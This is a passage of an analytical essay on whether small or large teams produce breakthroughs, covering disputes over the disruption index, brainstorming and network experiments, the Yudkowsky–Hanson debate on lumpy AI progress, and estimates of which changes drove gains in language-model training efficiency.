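Wu and colleagues calculated the disruption index for tens of millions of papers, patents and software projects. As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Single authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. The citation result is hard to reconcile with the large citation advantage of teams in science and engineering, perhaps because it combines many fields and six decades. The version published in 2019, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, reaches the same conclusions with more than 65 million works.

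Smaller teams drew on older and less popular work, while larger teams drew more on recent successes. Smaller teams also received recognition later. Wu and colleagues also found that successful work by small teams later became the basis for successful work by large ones. This is roughly what we would expect if small teams had the new ideas and large teams developed them.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the pattern arose because unusually original people prefer to work alone. They compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, accounting for the papers' topics, and nearly two thirds of the effect remained. So if the index is sound, most of the difference doesn't come from a few exceptional people avoiding large teams. But scientists may save their riskier ideas for smaller projects, so this doesn't prove that adding a colleague makes a project less original.

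Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government funders, small teams were just as likely as large ones to develop existing work. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because reviewers are cautious, applicants write cautious proposals to please them, or small teams with grants feel bound to their plans.

### The problem of longer reference lists

A paper's score depends partly on how many sources it cites. Suppose the paper with a score of 0.4 had also cited ten well-known background works. Of the 60 later papers that cited only the new paper, 30 also cite one of those works, so they move from i to j, which makes i = 30 and j = 50. Another 120 papers cite the background works but not the new paper, which raises k from 20 to 140. The index is now (30 − 50)/220, or about −0.09, so the paper has gone from disruptive to slightly developmental, although its research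 and all the later papers are the same.

This matters for any comparison between groups that cite differently. Park, Leahey and Funk reported in 2023 that science and invention had become less disruptive over time, but reference lists have also become longer. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) re-examined papers from 1995 to 2015, adjusted for such changes, and found that the remaining trend was no larger than noise. This seriously weakens claims of a decline during those two decades, but the reanalysis doesn't cover earlier ones.

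Missing data can have a similar effect. If a database contains none of a paper's references, j and k are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 once anyone cites it. Disruption will seem to fall over time if such gaps are more common in older records. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the reported decline to faults in the data.

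Huang and Xie (October 2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, raised the same kind of objection to the team-size result. They analysed 47 million papers, excluding those with fewer than five references, many of which are editorials and comments. Larger teams cited more sources. The average disruption index fell steeply as reference lists grew to about 30 items, then levelled off near zero. This curve was almost the same for teams of different sizes. Huang and Xie found a similar curve in artificial citation networks whose links they had shuffled to remove any real disruption.

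They then randomly deleted references from team papers until their reference lists were as short as those of single-author papers. In the altered data, disruption rose with team size.

This correction probably goes too far. If a paper has 30 references and the researchers delete 20 at random, they have a two-in-three chance of deleting the one it depends on most. Authors who listed only ten sources would probably have kept that one. The deletion can therefore hide how much a team relied on earlier work and make its paper look more disruptive than it was. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors remain, and describe the exercise as a diagnostic rather than an estimate of the effect of team size.

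### A second index and a reply

Huang and Xie also calculated the index separately for each of a paper's references and took the average, so that adding a reference would not automatically lower the score. This average rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it rose in all four broad areas of science they examined.

They tested both measures on six sets of celebrated papers, including those behind Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards. A useful measure of breakthroughs should usually rank a celebrated paper above an ordinary one. The average did so 94–98% of the time, depending on the set. The standard index's success rate ranged from 79% for the Turing Award to 26% for the journal *Science*'s breakthroughs of the year, where reversing its rankings would have been more accurate.

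Nobel papers also had larger teams than other papers from the same field and decade, averaging 6.45 authors against 2.22. I'm cautious about the 6.45 figure because a few enormous collaborations can raise an average a lot. In a set of about 500 papers, one paper with 500 authors would add about one author to the average.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, which returned to the paper on sodium atoms. That paper scores −0.55 on the standard index and +0.61 on the new average. It scored −0.59 against the most important earlier work, which had produced a condensate of rubidium atoms a few months before. But it scored +0.89 and +0.96 against two much less cited papers on trapping atoms, and these count as much in the average as the rubidium paper.

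Suppose N later papers cite the new paper, a of them also cite a particular source, and b other papers cite the source but not the new paper. The new paper's score against that source is (N − 2a)/(N + b), which is negative only if a is more than half of N. A source with fewer than half as many citations as the new paper therefore can't produce a negative score, however much the new paper drew on it.

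Suppose a hypothetical paper has 1,000 citations and 30 sources. Of the papers that cite it, 900 also cite its main source, and another 2,100 papers cite that source but not the paper. The score against the main source is −800/3,100, or −0.26. Each of the other 29 sources has just 100 citations, and the score against each is +0.8 even though all 100 come from papers that also cite the hypothetical paper. The average over all 30 sources is +0.76, although 90% of the papers that cite the hypothetical paper also cite its main source. Huang and Xie also define a version that gives more weight to highly cited sources. That version would give +0.26 here, but their main results don't use it.

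The formula also favors highly cited papers, because the more citations a paper has, the fewer of its sources can produce a negative score. Prizewinning papers tend to have many citations, so a plain citation count might also have done well on the six sets. Larger teams also get more citations, which may partly explain their higher scores on the new measure.

Lin and colleagues found that 107 of 511 Nobel papers had negative scores on the standard index. The new average gave 106 of those papers positive scores. The new average is good at distinguishing celebrated papers from ordinary ones, but that is a different task from distinguishing a new direction from a major development of an old one. Lin and colleagues showed the difference by ignoring the sign of the standard index and using only its size, which raised the chance that it ranked a Nobel paper above an ordinary one from 78% to 89%.

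### Do small teams still look more disruptive?

Lin and colleagues also compared papers with the same number of references, using 9.4 million journal articles published up to 2015. Among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, teams were more likely than single authors to have scores in the lowest 5%, especially teams of ten or more. Longer reference lists therefore can't fully explain why large teams write so many strongly developmental papers.

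This is only half of the original claim. Important papers get extreme scores in either direction, so Nobel papers are overrepresented at both ends of the index, and large teams might be too. Lin and colleagues would need to make the same comparison for the highest 5% to show that small teams are more disruptive, but they report only the lowest 5%. Huang and Xie mention earlier work by Petersen and colleagues in which most of the negative relationship between team size and disruption disappeared after adjusting for the numbers of references and citations.

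The two sides also disagree about whether the standard index falls as reference lists get longer. Lin and colleagues say that it shows no consistent trend, while Huang and Xie found a steep fall up to about 30 references. Lin and colleagues used a different sample, limited to journal articles, but they don't explain why the shuffled networks should show the same fall.

There is reasonable evidence that large teams more often produce strongly developmental papers, but much weaker evidence that small teams more often produce disruptive ones. Comparing the same scientists across teams of different sizes doesn't settle the question, because a scientist may list more sources when writing with more colleagues. Huang and Xie limit their conclusion to scientific papers, so they haven't overturned the results for patents and software.

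Even a perfect disruption index would measure how later authors cite a paper, which is only indirectly related to who had the idea. A lone author can write a disruptive paper about something a colleague suggested, and one member of a fifty-person team may have thought of the whole project.

### Have AI tools changed the size of research teams?

AI could make research teams larger or smaller. It does some of the work that junior researchers used to do, but it also lets a laboratory take on more projects by making that work cheaper. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) cites evidence for both effects. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse found in 2026 that AI use in science is associated with larger teams, and Hao and colleagues found that scientists who adopt AI publish more and become project leaders sooner. In mathematics, one researcher directing an AI system can now complete work that used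 to need collaborators.

A link between AI use and team size can arise even if AI has no effect on teams. If each researcher has a 10% chance of using AI, 10% of single-author papers will involve it, compared with 41% of five-author papers, because only one of the five has to use it.

Fourie's model combines the two effects. A laboratory has a leader, whose judgement is in fixed supply, and a set of tasks for people or AI to carry out. As AI takes over a larger share of the tasks, each unit of research gets cheaper and the laboratory does more of it. The number of people it employs, apart from the leader, is the amount of research multiplied by the share of tasks that people still do. With Fourie's benchmark values, under which AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs, the model implies these figures for work that AI could in principle do entirely:

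| Share of tasks done by AI | Amount of research (1 = before AI) | People employed, apart from the leader (1 = before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 64 | 6.4 |
| 93% | 93 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 |

In the model, teams grow until AI does about 93% of the tasks, then shrink quickly until only the leader is left. If people always have to do more than about 7% of the tasks, the team never shrinks. Growth this large depends on wages and AI prices staying the same as laboratories grow, and on one leader being able to use 93 times as much research. The model is therefore more useful for showing that AI can enlarge teams before it shrinks them than for predicting how large they will get.

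Fourie has so far found no clear sign that AI is changing the size of teams. He followed 2,279 heads of research groups through 36,186 preprints, which are papers posted online before journal publication. If AI were already enlarging teams, author lists should have grown faster in work that involves less handling of physical things, such as theory and programming, than in other work. He detected no such difference through December 2025.

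That result is weak evidence of what widespread use of AI would do. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026, only 20% regularly used coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs), and the surge in use had begun only in late December 2025. Scientists also form their teams well before they post a paper. A laboratory can also grow by running more projects with the same number of authors on each. Author lists would not show that growth, but Fourie also found no change in the number of papers per group leader.

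Fourie forecasts that teams doing fully automatable work will peak in size around the middle of 2028, with a 90% range from 2027 to 2029. The forecast assumes that researchers eventually hand over every task that AI can do. If they stop somewhere between 80% and 100% of those tasks, there is only about an even chance of any peak in his model. He proposes to test the forecast in two fields where almost none of the work is physical, algebra and number theory, and theoretical computer science. If AI has taken over enough of the tasks there but author lists up to the end of 2029 show no peak, at least one of his assumptions is wrong.

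## Experiments on people producing ideas alone and in groups

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested whether working together helps people think of ideas by assigning participants, mostly students, to work alone or in groups.

### Brainstorming

Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, claimed that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Under his rules, participants produce as many ideas as they can, welcome wild ones, build on others' suggestions and criticise nothing.

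Taylor, Berry and Block tested the claim in 1958. They had 12 groups of four men brainstorm together while 48 other men worked on the same problems alone. Afterwards they sorted the 48 at random into 12 "nominal groups" of four and pooled each group's ideas, counting duplicates only once. The nominal groups had nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that had brainstormed together.

*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four found no difference, and all four used pairs. The participants weren't all students. *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples* (Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad, 1963) tested 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the manufacturer 3M, and also found that people produced more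 ideas when working apart.

Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations. People in a group may leave the work to others, worry about what the others will think, or lose ideas while waiting to speak.

To test the first, they gave 48 schoolboys 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. Some expected to be assessed on their own ideas, and others on the combined ideas of four people. Individual assessment raised output but left most of the gap between real groups, which averaged 32 ideas, and nominal groups, which averaged 84. The nominal groups also had more ideas that raters considered good (13 against 3). Average quality was about the same, so people working apart had more good ideas because they had more ideas overall.

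Fear of judgement also had some effect. Students produced fewer ideas, even when they worked alone, if they thought judges were listening behind a one-way mirror or other students would watch a video of them. But in a third experiment, making people feel judged did not significantly narrow the gap between real and nominal groups.

In the last experiment, 60 students thought of ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some sat in separate rooms, where lights showed when another member of their group was speaking. They had to wait until nobody else was speaking before they could speak.

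| Arrangement | Average number of different ideas from four people |
|---|---|
| Talking in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, able to hear one another | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, unable to hear one another | 46 |
| Separate rooms with lights, speaking at any time | 103 |
| Alone, without lights | 106 |

Taking turns therefore seems to cause most of the loss. Each arrangement had only three groups of four, but the difference between the first three rows and the last two is too large to put down to chance. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can keep only a few ideas in mind at once, so waiting to speak stops them from thinking of new ones. The groups in one room did not run short of time, since they talked for only 73% of the session. Hearing other people's ideas wasn't the main problem either, because participants who couldn't hear them did about as badly. *The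 Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992), an experiment with 171 students, also found that groups produced more ideas when members waited less.

This is a good reason not to rely on meetings for ideas, but scientists do most of their thinking when they don't have to wait for a turn to speak. And although four people talking together produced many fewer ideas than four people working separately, they still produced about twice as many as one person alone.

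### The quality of the best idea

A research group would usually rather have one outstanding idea than a hundred decent ones. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) therefore measured the quality of the best ideas as well as the number of ideas. They asked 44 students from a product design course to invent products that a sports shop or a home-furnishings shop could sell to students. Each student took part in two 30-minute sessions, one spent entirely in a team of four and the other split into 10 minutes alone and 20 minutes in a group of four. A panel of 41 business students rated the ideas' commercial value from 1 to 10, and 88 other students rated how likely they would be to buy each product.

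Groups whose members started alone produced 28 ideas on average, compared with 12 for teams. Their average idea had a slightly higher commercial value (4.8 against 4.5), and their top five ideas were clearly better (6.0 against 5.2).

Most of this advantage disappeared when the groups chose their own five best ideas. The chosen ideas had an average commercial value of 4.6 if the members had started alone and 4.8 if they had worked as a team, which was not a significant difference. Potential buyers still slightly preferred the choices of groups that had started alone. Neither kind of group chose ideas much better than its average, and the correlation between the groups' rankings and the judges' was below 0.2. People ranked their own ideas more accurately while they were still alone.

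Osborn had expected people to improve on one another's suggestions. Teams did produce more ideas that resembled the previous one, but Girotra and colleagues found that this did not make the ideas better. Their measure compares each idea only with the one before it, so it would miss an idea that combined two from ten minutes earlier.

### How many ordinary ideas is a better thinker worth?

Girotra and colleagues treat each idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality. We can use the same approach to compare a few ideas from an able person with many from ordinary people.

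If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 100 ideas from an average person will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.5. A more able person whose ideas are one standard deviation better on average would typically need only ten ideas to match the average person's best of 100.

She is worth more than that if only extremely good ideas will do:

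| Quality needed, in standard deviations above the average idea | Chance that an average person's idea reaches it | Chance that the abler person's idea reaches it | Average ideas needed to match one of hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 6.7% | 11 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 43 |

If a success has to be at least four standard deviations above the average idea, ten of her ideas are about as likely to include one as 430 ideas from an average person. If the curve holds that far out, ability matters most for the rarest successes, as in Sinatra and colleagues' model.

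The figure of 2.5 for the best of 100 also holds only if the ideas are independent, and people who trained in the same field may share a mistaken assumption. Suppose half the variance in quality comes from something shared by all 100 ideas. It raises or lowers them all together, so it doesn't help any of them stand out. The part that differs between ideas has a standard deviation of √0.5, or 0.71, so the best of the 100 is on average only 0.71 × 2.5, or about 1.8, standard deviations above the mean. The best of about 16 independent ideas would be just as good on average.

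The more able person's ideas are probably correlated too, since they all come from one mind. If half of their variance is also shared, the best of her ten ideas scores about 2.1. That is higher than the best of 100 ordinary ideas with the same correlation, but lower than the best of 100 independent ones. A large group therefore has a better chance of matching an exceptional person if its members think differently.

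Finally, somebody has to recognise the best idea. Suppose judgements of quality correlate at 0.2 with true quality, which is slightly better than the groups of students managed. The idea chosen from the 100 independent ones will then be, on average, 0.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the one chosen from the abler person's ten will be about 1.3 above it. One of her ideas chosen at random would be 1 standard deviation above the mean on average. Scientists can improve on these judgements by testing ideas, but testing 100 takes about ten times as much work as testing ten.

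### Copying other people's solutions

People who can see one another's results may end up with similar ideas even if they started with different ones. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), participants guessed numbers and saw how well their neighbours in a network had scored. People in the same group tended to converge on similar solutions even when a different solution was equally good.

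A group might search better if solutions spread slowly among its members. When everyone in a network is only a few steps from everyone else, the first decent solution soon reaches the whole group, and people who copy it stop looking elsewhere. Slower spread gives them more time to find something better.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether this happens. In a game called Wildcat Wells, players had 15 rounds to search a desert map for hidden oil. The experimenters designed the maps to favour exploration, but they found no evidence that slow networks did better. They thought the computer models behind the prediction misrepresented how people behave.

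Brackbill and Centola (2020) found the opposite in 16 competitions in which data scientists worked on complex statistical models. In every trial, both the average solution and the best solution were better in groups with slow networks.

The rules of the competitions reported in *Impact of network structure on collective learning* may explain some of the difference. Participants could improve their own solution only in small steps, but they could copy any solution that somebody else had found, however different it was from their own. The copied solution replaced their own, so copying ended that line of search. A scientist who reads about a rival's success can adopt the method and still continue her own project. Fast communication may therefore do less harm in science than in the competitions.

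Whom people copy also matters. In the simulations in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016), networks that spread solutions slowly did better when everyone copied the most successful person they could see, and fast networks did better when everyone copied the most common solution. In the simulations in *Copy or collaborate?*, copying too early hurt fully connected groups. They did better than slow ones if their members worked on solutions together before they began copying.

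### The collective brain

Fast communication also has benefits. On the collective-brain account, complex technologies are too hard for any one person to invent and come from populations that store and combine many people's small improvements. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a BaYaka population in Congo that collectively knew of 32 medicinal plants, although no individual knew all of them. Larger populations should be more inventive, and so should better-connected ones, because each person can learn from more people. Ability still matters, since a larger population is also more likely to include somebody highly skilled.

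The account seems to imply that a group should connect all its members to one another. *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) tested this with a computer task. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students in groups of six tried to cure a virus by combining six ingredients. The best remedies required two different intermediate discoveries. In some groups, all six members could always see one another's solutions. The other groups worked in three pairs that exchanged members twice, according to the review *Collective minds*.

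None of the fully connected groups produced the most complex remedies, but many of the partly separated ones did. ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that 58% of the members of partly separated groups succeeded. That figure may be a percentage of groups, not members. If half of the 24 groups were partly separated, 58% would be seven of 12. Even with so few groups, a difference of seven to none would be unlikely to arise by chance.

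Derex and Boyd found that the partly separated groups produced more diverse solutions. One pair could make the first discovery while another made the second, and a student who changed pairs could combine them. Students who could see everything were more likely to develop the same solution, so they had less to combine.

In this experiment, people found the solution by working on different approaches and then sharing them. Nobody could have reached it by copying the current leader, and no exceptional person had to discover both halves. But Derex and Boyd designed the task to have two halves. If a problem has only one promising route, people working separately will mostly repeat one another's mistakes. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* concludes from experiments and models that an intermediate level of connection can be best, because too little contact leaves people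 with nothing to combine.

People also have to understand what others have made. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, some participants could see which resources another player had combined to make an invention, so they could easily copy it. Others saw only the finished item and had to work out how to make it. Readers face the same problem when a laboratory publishes a result without a usable method.

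### Short tasks and long projects

Almost anyone in these experiments could have attempted the whole task, such as suggesting ways to reduce unemployment. The experiments therefore leave out the need for specialists, which Jones thinks drives scientists into teams. Building the microprocessor, for example, took knowledge that Federico Faggin had and Ted Hoff lacked, so a team made up of copies of Hoff could not have built it without learning what Faggin knew.

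Girotra and colleagues mention Kavadias and Sommer's argument that brainstorming groups may do badly in laboratories because the problems are too simple. For a problem that requires several kinds of expertise, the benefits of exchanging knowledge could outweigh the disadvantage of taking turns. The 3M study partly addresses the complaint that experimenters only test students, since its participants were scientists, but they were brainstorming on assigned problems, not working on their own research.

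Feedback also comes much faster in laboratory experiments than in scientific research. Players in the network experiments got a score for each attempt, so they could see which solutions were worth copying. Scientists may wait years to learn how well an approach works, and meanwhile they have to judge it by its author's reputation or their own sense of what is promising. The experiments therefore can't show how many good directions a field abandons because its leaders prefer another.

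These experiments also show little about individual ability. Girotra and colleagues found large differences in how well people performed, and suggested that organisations might do best to identify the strongest idea generators and employ only them. But they did not test whether the same people would do best again, so the differences could have been partly luck. Their teams also had not worked together for long. Among the inventors Jaravel and colleagues studied, partnerships seemed to grow more valuable over several projects, and a half-hour session is too short for that to happen.

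## Breakthroughs and leading researchers in the AI field itself

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on lumpy progress

Since 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson have disagreed about whether AI will advance through a few large ideas or many small ones. Hanson calls progress "lumpy" if it comes from a few large ideas. In that case, a team that found a large enough idea could get far ahead of everyone else. If progress consists of thousands of small improvements by different teams, no single system is likely to outpace the rest of the world.

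Yudkowsky thinks that an intelligent system's architecture, or basic design, matters most, and that good architectures come from a few deep insights. During the original debate he guessed that about ten were still missing, or perhaps only one or two. He pointed out that humans had a better architecture than chimpanzees, which seemed to him to matter a lot. An AI system with the right architecture could likewise learn for itself much of what people took centuries to work out, and then improve its own design.

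Robin Hanson thought the human advantage was a one-time gain from becoming able to accumulate knowledge through culture. He accepts that big insights exist, but says research on innovation clearly shows that most of the value usually comes from many small ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he gives the example of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. Its performance rose in jumps, but the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. He adds that a big insight usually needs many small ones before it works.

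### Was AlphaGo Zero evidence for big insights?

In October 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. It was also simpler than earlier versions, using one neural network instead of two. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that this fitted his position better than Hanson's. The program played better after discarding centuries of human knowledge about Go. A single laboratory had pulled ahead with a simple design, and within about two years Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human.

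Hanson replied that one big advance in AI shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how AI advances are distributed, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change their estimate of how earthquakes are distributed. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

He is right about two jumps, but one is still some evidence that AI is lumpy. Suppose jumps of this size happen on average twice a decade if AI is lumpy and once every 20 years if it isn't. The chance of at least one in a decade is 86% if AI is lumpy and 39% if it isn't. Someone who thought the two views equally likely should become 69% confident that AI is lumpy after learning that a decade had at least one jump, and 87% confident after learning that it had at least two.

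Hanson also objected that Go is a narrow task. Programmers have long had simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list, but they solve most real problems by combining many tools in complicated ways. More general systems built since then partly support both sides. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so accumulated human knowledge turned out to matter a great deal, but they do a wide range of tasks with one fairly simple architecture, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

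### Hanson's citation test

Hanson proposed using citations, rather than famous examples, to test whether machine learning advances in unusually large lumps. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year gives a distribution that is close to lognormal and has nearly the same shape in most disciplines. If machine learning is lumpier than other fields, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers. Hanson expected no such concentration, even in recent years.

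It is unclear whether anyone has made this comparison for machine learning. In his 2019 interview, Hanson described the common shape as a general feature of academia, not as a finding about recent AI research.

The test could also mislead because, as Hanson acknowledged, citations may depend on how an advance ranks within its field, not on its size. Suppose the five best papers in one field are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and those in another are worth 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. If the best paper in any field gets half the citations, the second-best a quarter and so on, the two fields will have identical citation distributions. Hanson thought this would be surprising, but if researchers in every field often copy one another's references, all fields could have similarly skewed citations however lumpy their progress is. In Simkin's simulation, such copying produced very unequal citations without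 any differences in the quality of papers.

Even a correct measure of the size of ideas might not predict jumps in what a system can do. A commenter on Hanson's post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb. Many small improvements each left the yield at zero, until together they produced a working bomb with a yield of 22 kilotons.

### Which changes made AI training more efficient?

AI researchers can measure progress more directly by how much less computing power a new method needs to reach the same result. If it needs 20 units where the old method needed 100, the gain is fivefold. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 review by Grace, who found that improvements in areas such as chess, Go and physics simulation tended to be incremental and fairly smooth over the years. This favours Hanson's view, though Grace warned that people pay more attention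 to problems on which progress is fast.

Language models seem to have progressed less evenly. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes were responsible. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern language model with an older version and measured how much more computing the model needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from the change of architecture, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older kind of model, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

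The LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older kind of model, reads a passage one word at a time. Its successor, the transformer, lets each word draw directly on other words in the passage. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with C, the amount of computing used in training. Excluding the part of the prediction error that no model can remove, the transformer's error fell as C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's as C^(−0.067).

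An LSTM therefore needs computing proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with computing C. The transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39. A tenfold increase in C multiplies that advantage by about 2.4, and a millionfold increase multiplies it by more than 200.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2023, using the general trend in computing among notable AI models, not the steeper trend among the top performers. Because the gains multiply, they compared the changes by the logarithms of their gains:

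| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The change in the second row corrected a mistake. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended increasing model size much faster than training data. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that both should grow at the same rate. By these estimates, two changes account for 88% of the progress, which makes it much lumpier than Hanson's account suggests.

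The exact figures are uncertain because the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the 2023 estimate involves about 100,000 times as much computing as the largest LSTM run. If the difference between the two exponents is off by 25% either way, the total gain could be anywhere from about 500-fold to 36,000-fold, although the two big changes still account for most of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that progress has mostly benefited large-scale training, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. Epoch AI's caution seems right about the size of the effect, because the 352-fold gain is a projection, but the experiments do show the transformer's advantage growing within the range they tested.

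The gains also look much smaller for models trained with little computation. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, Gundlach and colleagues think the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from hardware in ten years.

The way researchers measure progress can also make one discovery, combined with growing amounts of computing, look like a steady stream of discoveries. If a company had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only increased its computing, its measured advantage over LSTMs would have kept growing every year. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which the same series of models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but doesn't improve compared with ordinary transformers.

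### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same data, so their experiments could not measure improvements in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a public model design and a public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the different combinations. By 2025, better data had reduced the computing needed to reach a given score on a set of fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, and better model designs had reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

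This is consistent with the 72% for the transformer. The earliest design in Patel and Han's study, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so they left out the biggest change in Gundlach and colleagues' list. A field can make one large advance in design and then spend years on smaller improvements, many of them to its data. Patel and Han also warn that better data may matter less for large models, and that new designs may have been useful mainly because they made larger-scale training possible.

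Better data does not come from a single insight, so Hanson's account fits this work well. According to Epoch AI, developers moved from messy web pages to heavily filtered text and text written by other models, and they spend billions of dollars on data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, thinks changes to the algorithms themselves have recently begun to matter more, for example in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Gundlach and colleagues have figures only up to 2023, before models that reason at length, but they cite an estimate that switching to these models was worth a tenfold increase in computing. That would make the switch another large lump.

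*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and once in a while tenfold. About 13 of the 1.2-fold improvements, multiplied together, equal one tenfold improvement. If a company finds more than 13 of them for every tenfold one, the small improvements contribute more in total.

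Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, doubt that ideas, large or small, were decisive. Their interviews and computational history of the field led them to conclude that deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) took over because it benefited most from large datasets and faster computers, not because of a major intellectual advance. They also credit benchmarks, which score every method on the same task, with giving researchers a clear goal and helping the field absorb new people quickly. This account explains deep learning's success over other approaches better than it explains the success of transformers over LSTMs, since Gundlach and colleagues gave transformers and LSTMs the same data and still found a growing gap.

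### The transformer paper

The transformer comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer, Niki Parmar, Jakob Uszkoreit, Llion Jones, Aidan Gomez, Łukasz Kaiser and Illia Polosukhin. Researchers had already been adding attention, a technique that lets one word draw on others, to networks that read one word at a time. The paper proposed relying on attention and dropping the word-by-word reading.

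Eight people made even the largest step in Gundlach and colleagues' list, and they built on an existing technique. The paper that corrected the balance between model size and data has 22 authors. Together, the two papers have 30 authors, a tiny fraction of the field, but an author list doesn't show how many of them were essential to the work.

Shazeer was later the sole author of a 2020 paper on a small component of the transformer. Most modern designs in the tradition Gundlach and colleagues studied use a version of this component, but Gundlach and colleagues found that changes to it bring only a small gain. The same researcher can contribute to a huge advance and a minor one, as we would expect if a result depends on the project as well as the person.

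Nobody knows how long the field would have taken to find the transformer without these eight authors. Many researchers already wanted to improve language processing, and popular problems tend to attract several potential discoverers. But a rival also needed enough computing power to see how well the idea worked. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in their smallest comparison and 29 times as efficient in a larger one. They point out that some methods might even do worse than existing ones at small scales but better at large ones. Researchers with small budgets could come up with such a method and reasonably abandon it.

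The transformer was a large single advance, but it did not leave one team permanently ahead, because its inventors published it and competitors could use it. In the passage quoted above, Amodei says that all of today's models use the basic transformer. Yudkowsky and Hanson's debate tends to join the claim that one idea can be a large advance with the claim that it will leave one team permanently ahead. In this case, Yudkowsky seems closer to the truth about the size of the idea, and Hanson about how far its benefits spread. The next big idea might spread more slowly if the company that finds it keeps it secret.

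### What researchers' pay shows

AI companies value some researchers far more than others. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of annual pay, from about $50,000 for a postdoc to over $30 million for the most sought-after researchers. Those at the top earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues at leading AI companies, which might suggest that they are at least ten times as good.

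Epoch AI explains why large differences in pay don't imply equally large differences in ability. The economist Sherwin Rosen described a "superstar effect" that turns small differences in ability into large differences in pay. It occurs only when one person's work reaches a very large market and a larger quantity of slightly worse work is a poor substitute. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, but he got far more attention than the runner-up, and two slightly slower runners can't combine to beat him.

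AI research meets both conditions to some extent. An improvement to one model can reach almost a billion ChatGPT users. Companies also have limited computing power, so they can't make up for choosing worse experiments just by hiring more people to run them.

Epoch AI imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar researcher gets useful insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" one from two. Hiring a second very good researcher would not add any insights, because the two would share the same ten experiments. To get a third insight, they would need 15 experiments. If each cost $10 million, the extra five would cost $50 million, so the company could sensibly pay the superstar nearly $50 million more for being 1.5 times as good.

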